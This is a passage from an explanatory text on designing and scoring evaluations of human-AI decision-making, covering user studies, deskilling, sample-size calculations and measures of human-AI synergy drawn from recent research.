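The result may also depend on which interpretable model the developers choose. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Two methods were usually best at predicting a quantity, but when the task was to sort cases into two classes, as at the inspection desk, the ranking changed from one dataset to the next. Methods that search for the simplest possible model took much longer to train. The study included no opaque models, so it cannot show how much performance developers lose by choosing an interpretable one. It does suggest that a developer who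 tries only one interpretable model may overestimate that loss.

For data in tables, the evidence suggests an average loss of at most a point or two, and sometimes none. A firm cannot tell from an average over other people's datasets whether its own system meets a 1-point margin, so it still has to run the paired test.

### Accurate models and unsuccessful users

An AI that passes the capability check may still do little to help its users. Bean and colleagues tested this with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone who falls ill at home and agreed on the right response to each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant medical conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group who could use any source they normally would at home.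 Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table shows the share of responses that named at least one relevant condition and the share that chose the right level of care.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
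| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a model were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care. They were worse at naming relevant conditions, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times theirs.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of their conversations with people, compared with 91% to 99% when they had the full scenario. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out some of the necessary information. People also failed to pick out the correct suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct, compared with 39% of the conditions in people's final answers.

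Part of the gap therefore arises because the models received a complete description in the check but only what the person thought to type when in use. An AI that photographs each part at an inspection desk would not have this problem, because its input is the same in both cases. An evaluator of a chat system can narrow the gap by including incomplete and badly worded messages in the check.

Two cheaper substitutes for human participants did not predict how real people performed. The first was a set of 236 questions from medical licensing exams about the same conditions. On some topics, models scored above 80% while the people using them scored below 20%. The second was a simulation in which a language model played the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people, and their scores across scenarios were unrelated to real people's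 scores. They also varied too little. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did.

Bean and colleagues tested models from 2024. Newer models would probably do better alone, but the researchers consider it unclear whether people using them would do better too. They cite similar results for professionals, including a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and worse than the AI alone.

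Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models that do well on biology benchmarks help beginners in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025. Over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks that modelled the stages of producing a virus. Three core tasks formed the main outcome, and 4 of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed them, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%).

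The trial doesn't rule out that the models helped. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and with so few successes the test had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with the models also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

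Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons why benchmarks might overstate the models' value to beginners. First, experts write benchmark questions in technical language, whereas beginners may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. Second, some of the skill is physical. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that text can only describe.

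If a person will make the final decision, developers can train an AI to improve the person and AI's joint result instead of the AI's own accuracy. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, did this for a task of sorting photographs into five dog breeds, which people find hard, and five everyday objects, which they find easy. The researchers collected 4,644 human judgements of 500 images and used them to simulate people's answers and confidence, rather than testing the AI with live users.

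In the simulation, people keep their own answer when they are confident. When they are unsure, the probability that they follow the AI equals the share of confident cases on which the AI agrees with them. An AI that contradicts people when they are confident therefore has less influence when they are unsure. For example, suppose people are right on 40% of the cases they are unsure about. If an AI is right on 70% of those cases and agrees with people on 80% of the confident ones, people using it get 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64% of the unsure cases right. If another AI is right on 75% of the unsure cases but agrees with people on only 60% of the confident ones, people using it get 61% right.

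People alone scored 65.1% on the photographs. The table shows how each AI performed by itself and with the simulated person.

| How Amin and colleagues trained the AI | AI alone | AI with simulated person |
|---|---|---|
| For its own accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| To agree with people where they are confident | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| To be right where people are unsure | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| For the pair's result | 65.0% | 70.9% |
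| As two specialist models, with the more confident one answering | 82.6% | 75.1% |

Among the four single models, the one trained for its own accuracy did best alone but only third best with a person. A firm that used the capability check to choose among them would have picked the wrong one for its inspectors. However, the differences among the top three pairs are small and depend on how well the simulation matches real people. The pair of specialists did best with a person, but still scored 7.5 points lower than the specialists did on their own.

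## Choosing the cases, the people and the length of the test

An AI that passes its capability check may help one group of people on one set of cases but not another group on other cases. The evaluator has to choose the people and the cases, and decide how long participants will work, what they will know and what their pay will depend on. Each choice can change the result even if the AI and its explanations stay the same.

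### The mix of cases

An explanation can only improve decisions that people would otherwise get wrong. If inspectors already judge 99% of the test parts correctly with the unexplained version, the explained version can raise their accuracy by at most one percentage point. DARPA's user studies likewise found that explanations help only when the task is difficult enough. According to Turek's summary of those studies, explanations also help more when the AI is wrong and are particularly valuable for edge cases, the unusual cases a system is most likely to mishandle. Turek gives no effect sizes, so an evaluator can use these findings to choose what kinds of cases to include but not how many.

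The mix of cases matters as much as their difficulty. At the invented inspection desk, where 10% of parts are defective, explanations help inspectors catch 10 more of every 100 defects, but this raises the share of parts judged correctly by only 1.0 point. If half the parts in the test were defective, the same inspectors would score 87.2% without explanations and 92.2% with them, a gain of 5.0 points.

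An evaluator who adds defective parts to measure misses more precisely should report results for defective and sound parts separately, and weight the two results by how common each kind of part is in real work. Weighting can't correct for changes in behaviour. An inspector who finds a defect in every other part may start to expect defects and flag parts more readily than they would at work.

To control difficulty, the evaluator can ask a separate group to judge the cases without AI, then sort the cases by the share of people who get each one right. This should happen before anyone on the team looks at the AI's explanations, or the team may pick the cases with the most convincing explanations.

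The type of case can change how much an AI appears to help. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* tested an AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Doctors measure the quality of these examinations by the adenoma detection rate, the share in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. Across 795 patients in Denmark, the rate was 59.1% with the AI and 46.6% without it, a gain of 12.5 percentage points. Among patients who had come for screening, it was 74.4% with the AI and 58.1% without it, a gain of 16.3 points.

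### Experts, novices and crowdworkers

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that the vast majority of experiments on explainable AI recruit people who are not experts in the task, and that most studies leave out some of the information about participants' expertise that readers would need to compare results. Studies that measure expertise usually ask participants to rate their own knowledge. The survey recommends using objective indicators of expertise and repeating earlier studies with a different group of people.

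Online workers are cheap and quick to recruit. In one experiment in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk were paid $1.40 to spend five to eight minutes learning to predict an image classifier's decisions. The researchers accepted only workers who had completed 5,000 earlier tasks with an approval rate above 98%. A filter like this finds conscientious workers, but not necessarily people who know the subject. Such workers are suitable for tasks that anyone can do, or for finding out whether an interface is confusing before experts test it.

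People with and without experience of a task can use the same AI differently. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), 95 experienced tutors and non-tutors judged whether a tutor had praised a student correctly, with advice from GPT-4 models. The advice was usually right, and the non-tutors tended to follow it, which raised their accuracy. The experienced tutors often overrode correct advice and so gained less than they could have. The two styles of explanation had no significant effect on accuracy and made the task slower. A test with only non-tutors would have overestimated how much the AI's advice would help working tutors.

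Experience doesn't always have this effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists, the doctors who perform colonoscopies. Those who had done fewer than 1,000 procedures found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 39.5% of examinations with an AI, up from 31.9% before they had it. The more experienced ones did not improve (26.7%, against 28.3% before). But in the Danish trial, which used the same AI product and the same 1,000-procedure threshold, the experts improved significantly, from 47.3% to 59.9%, and the non-experts did not.

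Several differences between the trials could explain this. They counted different kinds of growth, and the Norwegian trial excluded patients referred by the national screening programme and compared successive periods instead of assigning patients to a condition. A real effect can also go undetected in a small subgroup. Whatever the reason, an evaluator can't correct one group's result for experience afterwards. The participants should come from the people who will use the system, and the evaluator should record each one's experience and unaided score.

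### What participants know and what they earn

Participants, expert or not, can only choose well if the experiment gives them enough information to identify a good choice. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that many experiments don't. They define a decision problem as an uncertain fact, a set of possible actions, some information about the fact, and a scoring rule that gives the reward for each action under each outcome. The participant also has to know how the information relates to the fact. Their test is whether a perfectly rational person in the participant's position could work out the best action. If not, the researchers can't conclude that participants decided badly.

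Their main example is an imagined experiment in which people decide whether to book flights that may be delayed. An AI predicts delays, and participants learn that it is right 80% of the time. They start with $10 and lose $0.50 for each wrong choice, but nobody tells them how often flights are late. The AI also displays a confidence score, which doesn't help because the instructions don't make clear what it means.

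Participants need to know how common delays are to judge whether to heed the AI's warnings. Suppose the AI is right about 80% of delayed flights and 80% of punctual ones. If 100 flights in 1,000 are delayed, it gives 80 correct warnings and 180 false ones, so only 31% of its warnings are true and people should book anyway. If 500 in 1,000 are delayed, 80% of the warnings are true and people should heed them. Someone who obeys every warning relies on the AI too much in the first situation but behaves sensibly in the second, and participants who aren't told how common delays are can't tell which situation they are in.

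Participants' pay also has to match the score. In another version of the example, booking a flight earns $0.50 if it is punctual and loses $1 if it is delayed, while refusing a flight loses $0.50 if it is punctual and earns $0.80 if it is delayed. Participants earn the most on average by refusing any flight with more than about a 36% chance of delay. But if the researchers score answers by accuracy alone, the best scores come from refusing only flights with more than a 50% chance of delay. A participant who sensibly refuses flights with a 40% chance of delay would be marked wrong 60% of the time.

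Hullman and colleagues checked 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. In 39 of them the task had right answers, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only seven gave participants enough information in every condition, and three more did so in some conditions. Only seven clearly paid participants by the rule the researchers used to analyse the answers, and 14 paid a flat fee. Some studies quoted the AI's accuracy on one set of cases and then showed participants a set on which its accuracy was different. An evaluator who adds cases on which the AI fails could easily repeat this mistake.

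Professionals know things that the experimenter never told them. An inspector may have heard, for example, that a supplier changed its steel last month. A test that uses only photographs leaves out such knowledge, which inspectors could use to correct the AI, so the inspector and the AI together may look less useful than they would be at work. Hullman and colleagues warn against assuming that this knowledge fills the gaps in the instructions, because the researchers would then be testing how well participants' beliefs happen to match the dataset. They suggest collecting each person's own answer before showing the AI's and treating it as part of the available information. Asking for an answer first may change behaviour, since people who have committed to an answer may be slower to give it up.

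The argument limits what researchers can conclude from a loosely specified experiment, but it doesn't invalidate every such experiment. If people score higher with an AI than without it in a randomised test, the AI caused the gain, even if the instructions were incomplete. That may be enough for a firm deciding whether to install a system. The evaluator needs the full specification to claim that inspectors trusted the AI too much, or to compare their score with the best possible one. It also helps to calculate beforehand how much a perfectly rational participant would gain from seeing the AI's output. If the gain is tiny, participants have little reason to look at the output.

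### Whether participants learn the right answers

Even with good instructions, people may need experience to learn when an AI is reliable. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis. The typical study had a single session and no practice, and the median number of cases per person was 30. Only 10 studies gave outcome feedback, telling participants the correct answer after they decided.

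The re-analysis expressed synergy as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. The brackets in the table show the range that contains the true value with 95% probability under the statistical model.

| | No outcome feedback | Outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All results | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Results with AI explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

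When people had explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two working alone. With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better than either alone, but the uncertainty range includes zero and is based on 24 results, compared with 148 without feedback. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can use feedback to check the AI's reliability. For example, an inspector who learns that the AI's warnings about "surface scratches" are usually false can discount the next one. Without feedback, the inspector would find that warning as convincing as any other.

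This evidence is correlational, because none of the 74 studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. The studies with feedback may have had easier tasks, more motivated participants or AI systems whose mistakes were easier to spot. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis 12 times, each time accounting for one other characteristic of the studies, and the effects kept the same direction. However, they could not account for unrecorded differences. Feedback also doesn't guarantee that people will outperform the AI. In the experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues, one of the ten studies with feedback, only 14 of 200 people did.

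The feedback in a test should resemble the feedback at work. If a firm discovers bad brakes only when customers complain months later, a test that reveals the answer after every part will probably make the system look better than it is. A firm that could train its inspectors with feedback should include that training in the test, with a block of practice cases that show the answers followed by a scored block that doesn't. The practice block can't be very short because, as Hullman and colleagues point out, a person learns little about an AI from any single case.

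### Learning curves

If people improve with practice, the length of the test can decide which version scores higher. In an invented example, inspectors with explanations judge 91% of their first 50 parts correctly, because the explanations distract them, but settle at 94% after 150 parts. Inspectors without explanations score 93% throughout, so they would do better in a test of 50 parts but worse in a test of 500. Turek likewise reports from the DARPA studies that measures can change over time.

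*Measures for explainable AI* cites findings that people may need fewer than ten cases to form a reasonable idea of how an AI works and begin to trust it. They may still take much longer to reach their best performance. The evaluator can check whether they are still improving by plotting a learning curve, which shows the average score for each successive block of cases. If the curve is still rising when the test ends, the average score for the whole test understates what the person and the AI can do together.

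The paper also recommends trials-to-criterion, in which the evaluator sets a satisfactory standard and counts the cases each person needs to reach it. The evaluator can use this count to compare different systems on the same scale, and can repeat it with the explanations disabled to see whether they speed up learning.

The criterion has to cover enough cases that people are unlikely to meet it by luck. Suppose it is 95% correct. Someone whose true accuracy is 88% has a 29% chance of getting at least 19 out of 20 right, but a 1.5% chance of getting at least 95 out of 100. Some people will never reach the criterion, so the evaluator should report how many failed, along with the typical number of cases the rest needed.

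### Loss of skill after long use

Practice with an AI could also make people worse at working without it (deskilling). This matters wherever the AI may be unavailable or people must catch its mistakes. Few tests include the period without the AI that is needed to detect deskilling. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a meta-analysis of randomised trials, found that trainees detect more adenomas with the AI switched on, but none of the trials tested them afterwards with it off.

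The best-known field evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that began using AI at the end of 2021. From then on, the centres used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 examinations after the change. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

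*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects several objections from critics. The patients differed between the two periods, the researchers did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and other outcomes did not fall significantly, such as the number of advanced adenomas per examination, which stayed at about 0.06. The fall in detection persisted after adjustment for patients' age and sex, which answers part of the first objection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that seasonal changes or a trend over time could explain the result.

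Pedersen and colleagues designed the Norwegian trial to look for the same problem. Each of the 13 endoscopists worked without the AI, then with it, then without it again, for 5,013 examinations in total. Between the first and last phases, the share of examinations with a polyp of at least 5 mm fell from 28.3% to 27.2% among the experienced doctors and rose from 31.9% to 36.3% among the others. Neither change was significant after adjusting for differences between patients. Six doctors did worse, five did better and two stayed about the same.

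Both studies may be right. When the researchers measured their unassisted work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade after people stop using the AI. But the Norwegian trial can't rule out a modest loss, particularly since some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. These doctors were also gaining experience during the roughly two-year study, which could have hidden a decline.

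Randomised experiments provide firmer evidence of short-term effects. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People performed better while they had AI help, but afterwards they performed worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants who had asked for help also performed worse after it ended, but they chose whether to ask, so weaker players may have asked more. The paper reports that later skill depended less on how often people asked than on how much of the reasoning they still did themselves.

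None of these studies compared an AI that gives reasons with one that doesn't, so they don't show whether explanations protect skills. Budzyń and colleagues list explainable AI among the possible remedies to investigate. To find out, an evaluator would need to test people on unassisted cases before and after a long period of use, and include a control group that does the same amount of work without AI.

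### How many judgements the test needs

The required size of a test depends mostly on the smallest difference it has to detect. Suppose the inspection desk wants to distinguish 93% of parts judged correctly from 94%, with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the difference is real. For two separate groups, the number of judgements per condition is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

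The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. The two accuracies are *p*₁ and *p*₂. With accuracies of 0.93 and 0.94, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.0651 + 0.0564) / 0.0001, or about 9,500.

These judgements have to be independent, and 100 judgements by one inspector aren't, because careful inspectors tend to be right more often than careless ones. The intraclass correlation measures this dependence as the share of the variation in results that comes from lasting differences between people. If it is 0.05 and each person judges *m* parts, the evaluator must multiply the number of judgements by 1 + (*m* − 1) × 0.05, which is 5.95 for 100 parts.

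| Parts judged by each person | Multiplier | People needed per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.45 | about 780 |
| 100 | 5.95 | about 570 |
| 1,000 | 50.95 | about 490 |

Longer sessions therefore reduce the number of participants needed only slightly. Going from 100 parts per person to 1,000 cuts the number of participants by only a seventh and multiplies the total work by nearly nine. The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption, and the evaluator should estimate the real figure from a pilot.

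Larger differences need far fewer people. Detecting the difference between the inspector alone (88%) and the inspector with the explained AI (94%) takes about 350 independent judgements per condition, or roughly 20 people judging 100 parts each. A test large enough to show that an AI helps may be nearly 30 times too small to show that its explanations help.

Changing the primary outcome also changes the sample size. The plan for the aircraft brakes requires explanations to raise the number of defects caught by at least 5 in 100. If explanations actually raise it from 80 to 90 in 100, the test needs about 785 independent judgements of defective parts per condition to show that the gain exceeds 5. With the same correlation, and 10 defective parts among each person's 100, the test needs about 114 people per condition. Making half the parts defective reduces this to about 55.

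Published studies often start from a conventional effect size instead. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) calculated that it needed at least 106 people in each of six groups to detect a "medium" effect. At the inspection desk, with 100 parts per person, groups of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 2.3 points, so they would probably miss the one-point gain. Power calculations can also be wrong. Pedersen and colleagues planned for 688 examinations per phase to detect a rise from 30% to 35%, but the formula above gives about 1,370 before allowing for clustering.

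Judgments can cluster by case as well as by person. If everyone judges the same 100 parts, one puzzling part may mislead them all, and the result may not hold for another 100 parts. The analysis should estimate a separate baseline for each person and each case. *The explanation makes sense* (2026) did this in a news classification study, where people changed 19.9% of their decisions after detailed AI explanations and 7.5% after brief ones.

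### When each person should see every condition

The samples above are large mainly because people differ. If every inspector works with both versions of the AI, each inspector's skill affects both scores and cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other. A test with about 180 people, each judging 50 parts with explanations and 50 without, could then detect the one-point gain. If each person used only one version, the test would need more than 1,100 people, also judging 100 parts each. Using both versions reduces the sample less if explanations help some inspectors much more than others.

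When each person works under several conditions, one condition can affect the next. An inspector who has read 50 explanations may have learned what to look for, and will still know it after the explanations are removed. Experiments on learning therefore usually give each person only one condition, as *Sparks of Explainability* did and as Shymanski and colleagues did with chess. Tests of skill loss usually do the same. So do tests with placebos, because people who have seen real explanations are likely to notice the empty ones.

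The Polish results suggest a similar problem for tests in which a hospital switches an AI on for some days and off for others. If using the AI makes doctors less observant on the days without it, their unassisted score falls and the AI looks more helpful than it is. Testers could detect this by including a group of doctors who never use the AI.

When the task is a quick judgement that people learn little from making, every participant should normally see all the conditions. Half should start with explanations and half without, so that practice and fatigue affect both conditions equally. The Norwegian trial used a fixed order, so its researchers couldn't separate the effect of the AI from that of time. No one should judge the same part twice, and each part should appear with explanations for some people and without them for others.

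A firm with few inspectors may have no alternative to giving each of them a long test. If the desk employs only 12, each would have to judge about 750 parts with each version to detect a one-point gain. That would take just under ten hours per inspector at the speeds in the example. The result would apply only to those 12 people, so a firm planning to hire new inspectors would have to test some of them as well.

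## Scoring the person and the AI together

At the end of the test, the evaluator has three scores on comparable cases: the person's alone, the AI's alone and the pair's. Call them *H*, *A* and *P*. Two subtractions turn them into results:

- Augmentation = *P* − *H*
- Synergy = *P* − max(*H*, *A*), where max means the larger of the two scores

Synergy, which many researchers call complementarity, is never larger than augmentation, and the two are equal when the person alone is at least as good as the AI.

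At the invented inspection desk, the inspector with the explained AI has an augmentation of 6.0 points and a synergy of 0.4 points, or four parts in 1,000. The four parts are a net figure, because the pair catches seven more defects than the explained AI alone but raises three more false alarms. Synergy is therefore positive for defects caught and negative for false alarms. If misses and false alarms have different costs, the evaluator should calculate synergy separately for each.

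### The ceiling

Neither subtraction shows how much better the pair could have done. For that, the evaluator needs to know how often the person and the AI are wrong on the same case. The ceiling is the score the pair would reach if it always believed whichever party was right:

- Ceiling = 100% − the share of cases that both parties get wrong

Suppose the inspector and the explained AI are both wrong on 20 of the 1,000 parts. The rest of the table follows from their scores.

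| Invented figures | Explained AI right | Explained AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector right | 836 | 44 |
| Inspector wrong | 100 | 20 |

The ceiling is 98.0%, 4.4 points above the AI alone, because the inspector gets 44 parts right that the AI gets wrong. The pair scores 94.0%, so it gains 0.4 of those 4.4 points.

The table also shows how good the inspector's judgement has to be for the pair to achieve synergy. The inspector and the AI disagree on 144 parts. If the pair keeps every answer they share, it gets 836 parts right before settling any disagreements. Always siding with the AI would settle 100 of the 144 disagreements correctly, or 69%. The pair settles 104 correctly, or 72%. Synergy requires the pair to settle a larger share of the disagreements correctly than the stronger party gets right alone, so a large gap between the parties makes it harder to achieve.

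To fill in such a table, the evaluator has to know how each person would judge each case without the AI, so people have to answer before they see its output. If answering first might change their behaviour, a separate group can judge the same cases unaided. The second group's answers can be used to estimate the ceiling for inspectors as a group, but not for any one inspector.

### Comparing studies that use different scales

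One experiment scores the percentage of correct diagnoses, another the quality of an essay and another the minutes a task takes. To combine them, researchers convert each difference into standard deviations with Hedges' *g*:

*g* = (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *s* × [1 − 3 / (4(*n*₁ + *n*₂) − 9)]

*M*₁ and *M*₂ are the average scores of the two groups, *s* is the standard deviation of scores within the groups, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of people. The part in square brackets corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate the standardised difference. When a lower number is better, as with errors or minutes, researchers reverse the sign so that a positive *g* always means an improvement.

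If the desk tested 50 inspectors per group and their scores varied as much as in the experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues, the 6.0 points of augmentation would give a *g* of 6.0 / 9.24 × 0.992 = 0.64. If their scores varied half as much, the same 6.0 points would give a *g* of 1.29. A large *g* can therefore come from a large gain or from a group of people with similar scores, so a firm deciding what to install needs the result in points.

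### What two meta-analyses found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that pools experiments reporting all three scores. It covers 106 experiments, with 370 results, from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people did better with an AI than alone, but the pair did worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Berger and colleagues later re-analysed the same papers for the effect of feedback.

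The same researchers have since automated the work. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents search for papers, decide which ones qualify, extract the numbers and recalculate the averages as new studies appear. The system covers only generative AI (systems such as chatbots that produce text or images), whereas the 2024 analysis covered mostly older kinds of AI. The table compares the 2024 results with the run of 26 October 2026, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

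| | 2024 analysis | October 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Results for augmentation | 370 | 1,955 |
| Results for synergy | 370 | 171 |
| Augmentation (*g*) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Synergy (*g*) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The two sets of papers hardly overlap, so the update is close to an independent repetition. It doesn't show that synergy has become rarer, because the two intervals for synergy overlap widely.

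The update's synergy figure is based on only 171 of its 1,955 results, because the rest didn't include a score for the AI alone. Those 171 results came from 54 experiments. Researchers who measure the AI alone may study different tasks from those who don't. Eight of the 54 experiments were outliers, and without them synergy rises to −0.20, which is still significantly below zero.

The augmentation figure has a different weakness, which is that smaller experiments reported larger gains. This pattern can arise when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. One standard check for missing studies found none, but Vaccaro and colleagues say this doesn't prove that none are missing.

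The automation can also introduce errors. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they call a sanity check. A second AI agent, using a model from a different developer, agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and found no wrong numbers in 30 papers. Models from different developers can still make the same mistakes, so the second agent may have missed some errors.

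Both averages also combine very different experiments. The *I*² statistic estimates how much of the variation between results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, and it was above 90% for augmentation and synergy in both analyses. An average of −0.35 is therefore a poor guide to what will happen in a particular workplace. The characteristics that separate good results from bad ones are more useful for predicting that.

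In the 2024 analysis, synergy depended most on whether the person or the AI did better alone. When the person was stronger, synergy was 0.46 (0.28 to 0.66), so the pair usually did better than either alone. When the AI was stronger, synergy was −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37). Synergy also varied by type of task. It was −0.27 when people chose among fixed options and 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image, though the 34 results for creation were too few to rule out zero. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis but were associated with greater augmentation in the 2026 analysis.

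In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned subtasks to the person and the AI in advance, and their average synergy of 0.22 was not statistically significant. In the update, dividing the labour was associated with greater augmentation and synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues treat such patterns as ideas to test in new experiments, because studies that divide the labour may also differ in other ways.

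### Why the stronger party matters

The fake hotel reviews and the bird photographs illustrate this pattern. Both tasks come from one set of experiments with the same interface, the same participant pool and an AI that was right 73% of the time. Only the accuracy of people working alone differed, at 55% for the reviews and 81% for the birds. Augmentation was 14 points for the reviews and 9 for the birds, but synergy was −4 points for the reviews and 9 for the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

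Some arithmetic supports this explanation. How well people settled their disagreements with the AI depends on how often both were wrong about the same case. If their errors were unrelated, people judging hotel reviews settled about 60% of the disagreements correctly and needed 69% to match the AI. People judging birds settled about 86% correctly and needed only 61% to match their own unaided score. The hotel group therefore needed a higher success rate than the bird group but had a lower one. Under the same assumption, the highest possible accuracy on the hotel task was about 88%, which left plenty of room to improve.

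### The conditions for synergy

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out exactly when a pair beats both of its members. They start with pairs that never abandon an answer the person and the AI share. Such a pair achieves synergy if, and only if, it meets two conditions:

- Human correction: when the final decision follows the person against the AI, the person is right more often than wrong.
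- Algorithmic correction: when the final decision follows the AI against the person, the AI is right more often than wrong.

Suppose the inspector overrides the AI on 44 of the 144 disagreements and is right on 24 of them. The inspector concedes the other 100, and the AI is right on 80 of those. The good overrides outnumber the bad ones by four, so the pair gets four more cases right than the AI alone. The good concessions outnumber the bad ones by 60, so the pair gets 60 more right than the inspector alone. Human correction is the condition that matters here because the AI is more accurate than the inspector. Any pair that meets it and keeps the answers that the person and the AI agree on will also meet the other condition.

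Real people sometimes abandon an answer that they share with the AI. To account for this, the evaluator counts the wrong shared answers that the person corrects, subtracts the correct ones that the person changes to wrong ones, and adds the result to both the pair's lead over the person alone and its lead over the AI alone. The pair achieves synergy if both leads are still positive. This rule only rearranges the definition of synergy, so evaluators cannot use it to predict which pairs will succeed, but they can find the decisions that lost a pair its advantage.

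Campagner and colleagues applied the framework to seven studies in which doctors gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. Five of the studies used a simulated AI. The published counts of each combination of right and wrong answers are enough to calculate the ceilings and the quality of the overrides.

| Task | Doctor alone | AI alone | Pair | Ceiling | Overrides that were right |
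|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 76.3% | 80.2% | 77.3% | 94.6% | 46% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59.3% | 70.0% | 66.4% | 79.9% | 41% |
| Bleeding risk on bowel videos | 73.0% | 83.5% | 77.9% | 92.9% | 39% |
| Inflammation of the small bowel | 77.7% | 80.8% | 80.3% | 89.7% | 49% |
| Spinal fractures on X-rays | 78.8% | 77.8% | 88.2% | 95.1% | 83% |
| Severity of ulcerative colitis | 82.6% | 80.0% | 84.2% | 94.6% | 59% |
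| Growths in the large bowel | 76.9% | 72.9% | 80.2% | 87.0% | 79% |

Doctors and the AI together did better than either alone in the last three studies, the only three in which the doctors were better than the AI. This matches the pattern in the 2024 meta-analysis. The largest gain came from the smallest study, which had 288 decisions about 12 X-ray images, so the size of that gain is uncertain.

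In each of the four studies, doctors who disagreed with the AI kept their own answer at least two-thirds of the time, and fewer than half of those overrides were right. These counts, from Campagner and colleagues, suggest that the doctors overrode the AI often but in the wrong cases. Campagner and colleagues explain the four failures differently, as a "dominance trap" in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. If the pattern in the counts is general, urging people to be more sceptical of a strong AI would make the results worse.

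The X-ray study also shows that the ceiling is not an absolute limit. In 14 cases the doctor's first answer and the AI's were both wrong, and in 10 of them the doctor changed to the correct answer. A second look at the image may have helped, regardless of the AI's advice.

### Errors in common

A pair has no room to improve if both parties make the same mistakes. The link between their errors and the ceiling is exact. Let *e*₁ and *e*₂ be the error rates of the person and the AI, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and rises towards 1 as they coincide. Then:

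Share that both get wrong = *e*₁*e*₂ + *ρ* √[*e*₁(1 − *e*₁) *e*₂(1 − *e*₂)]

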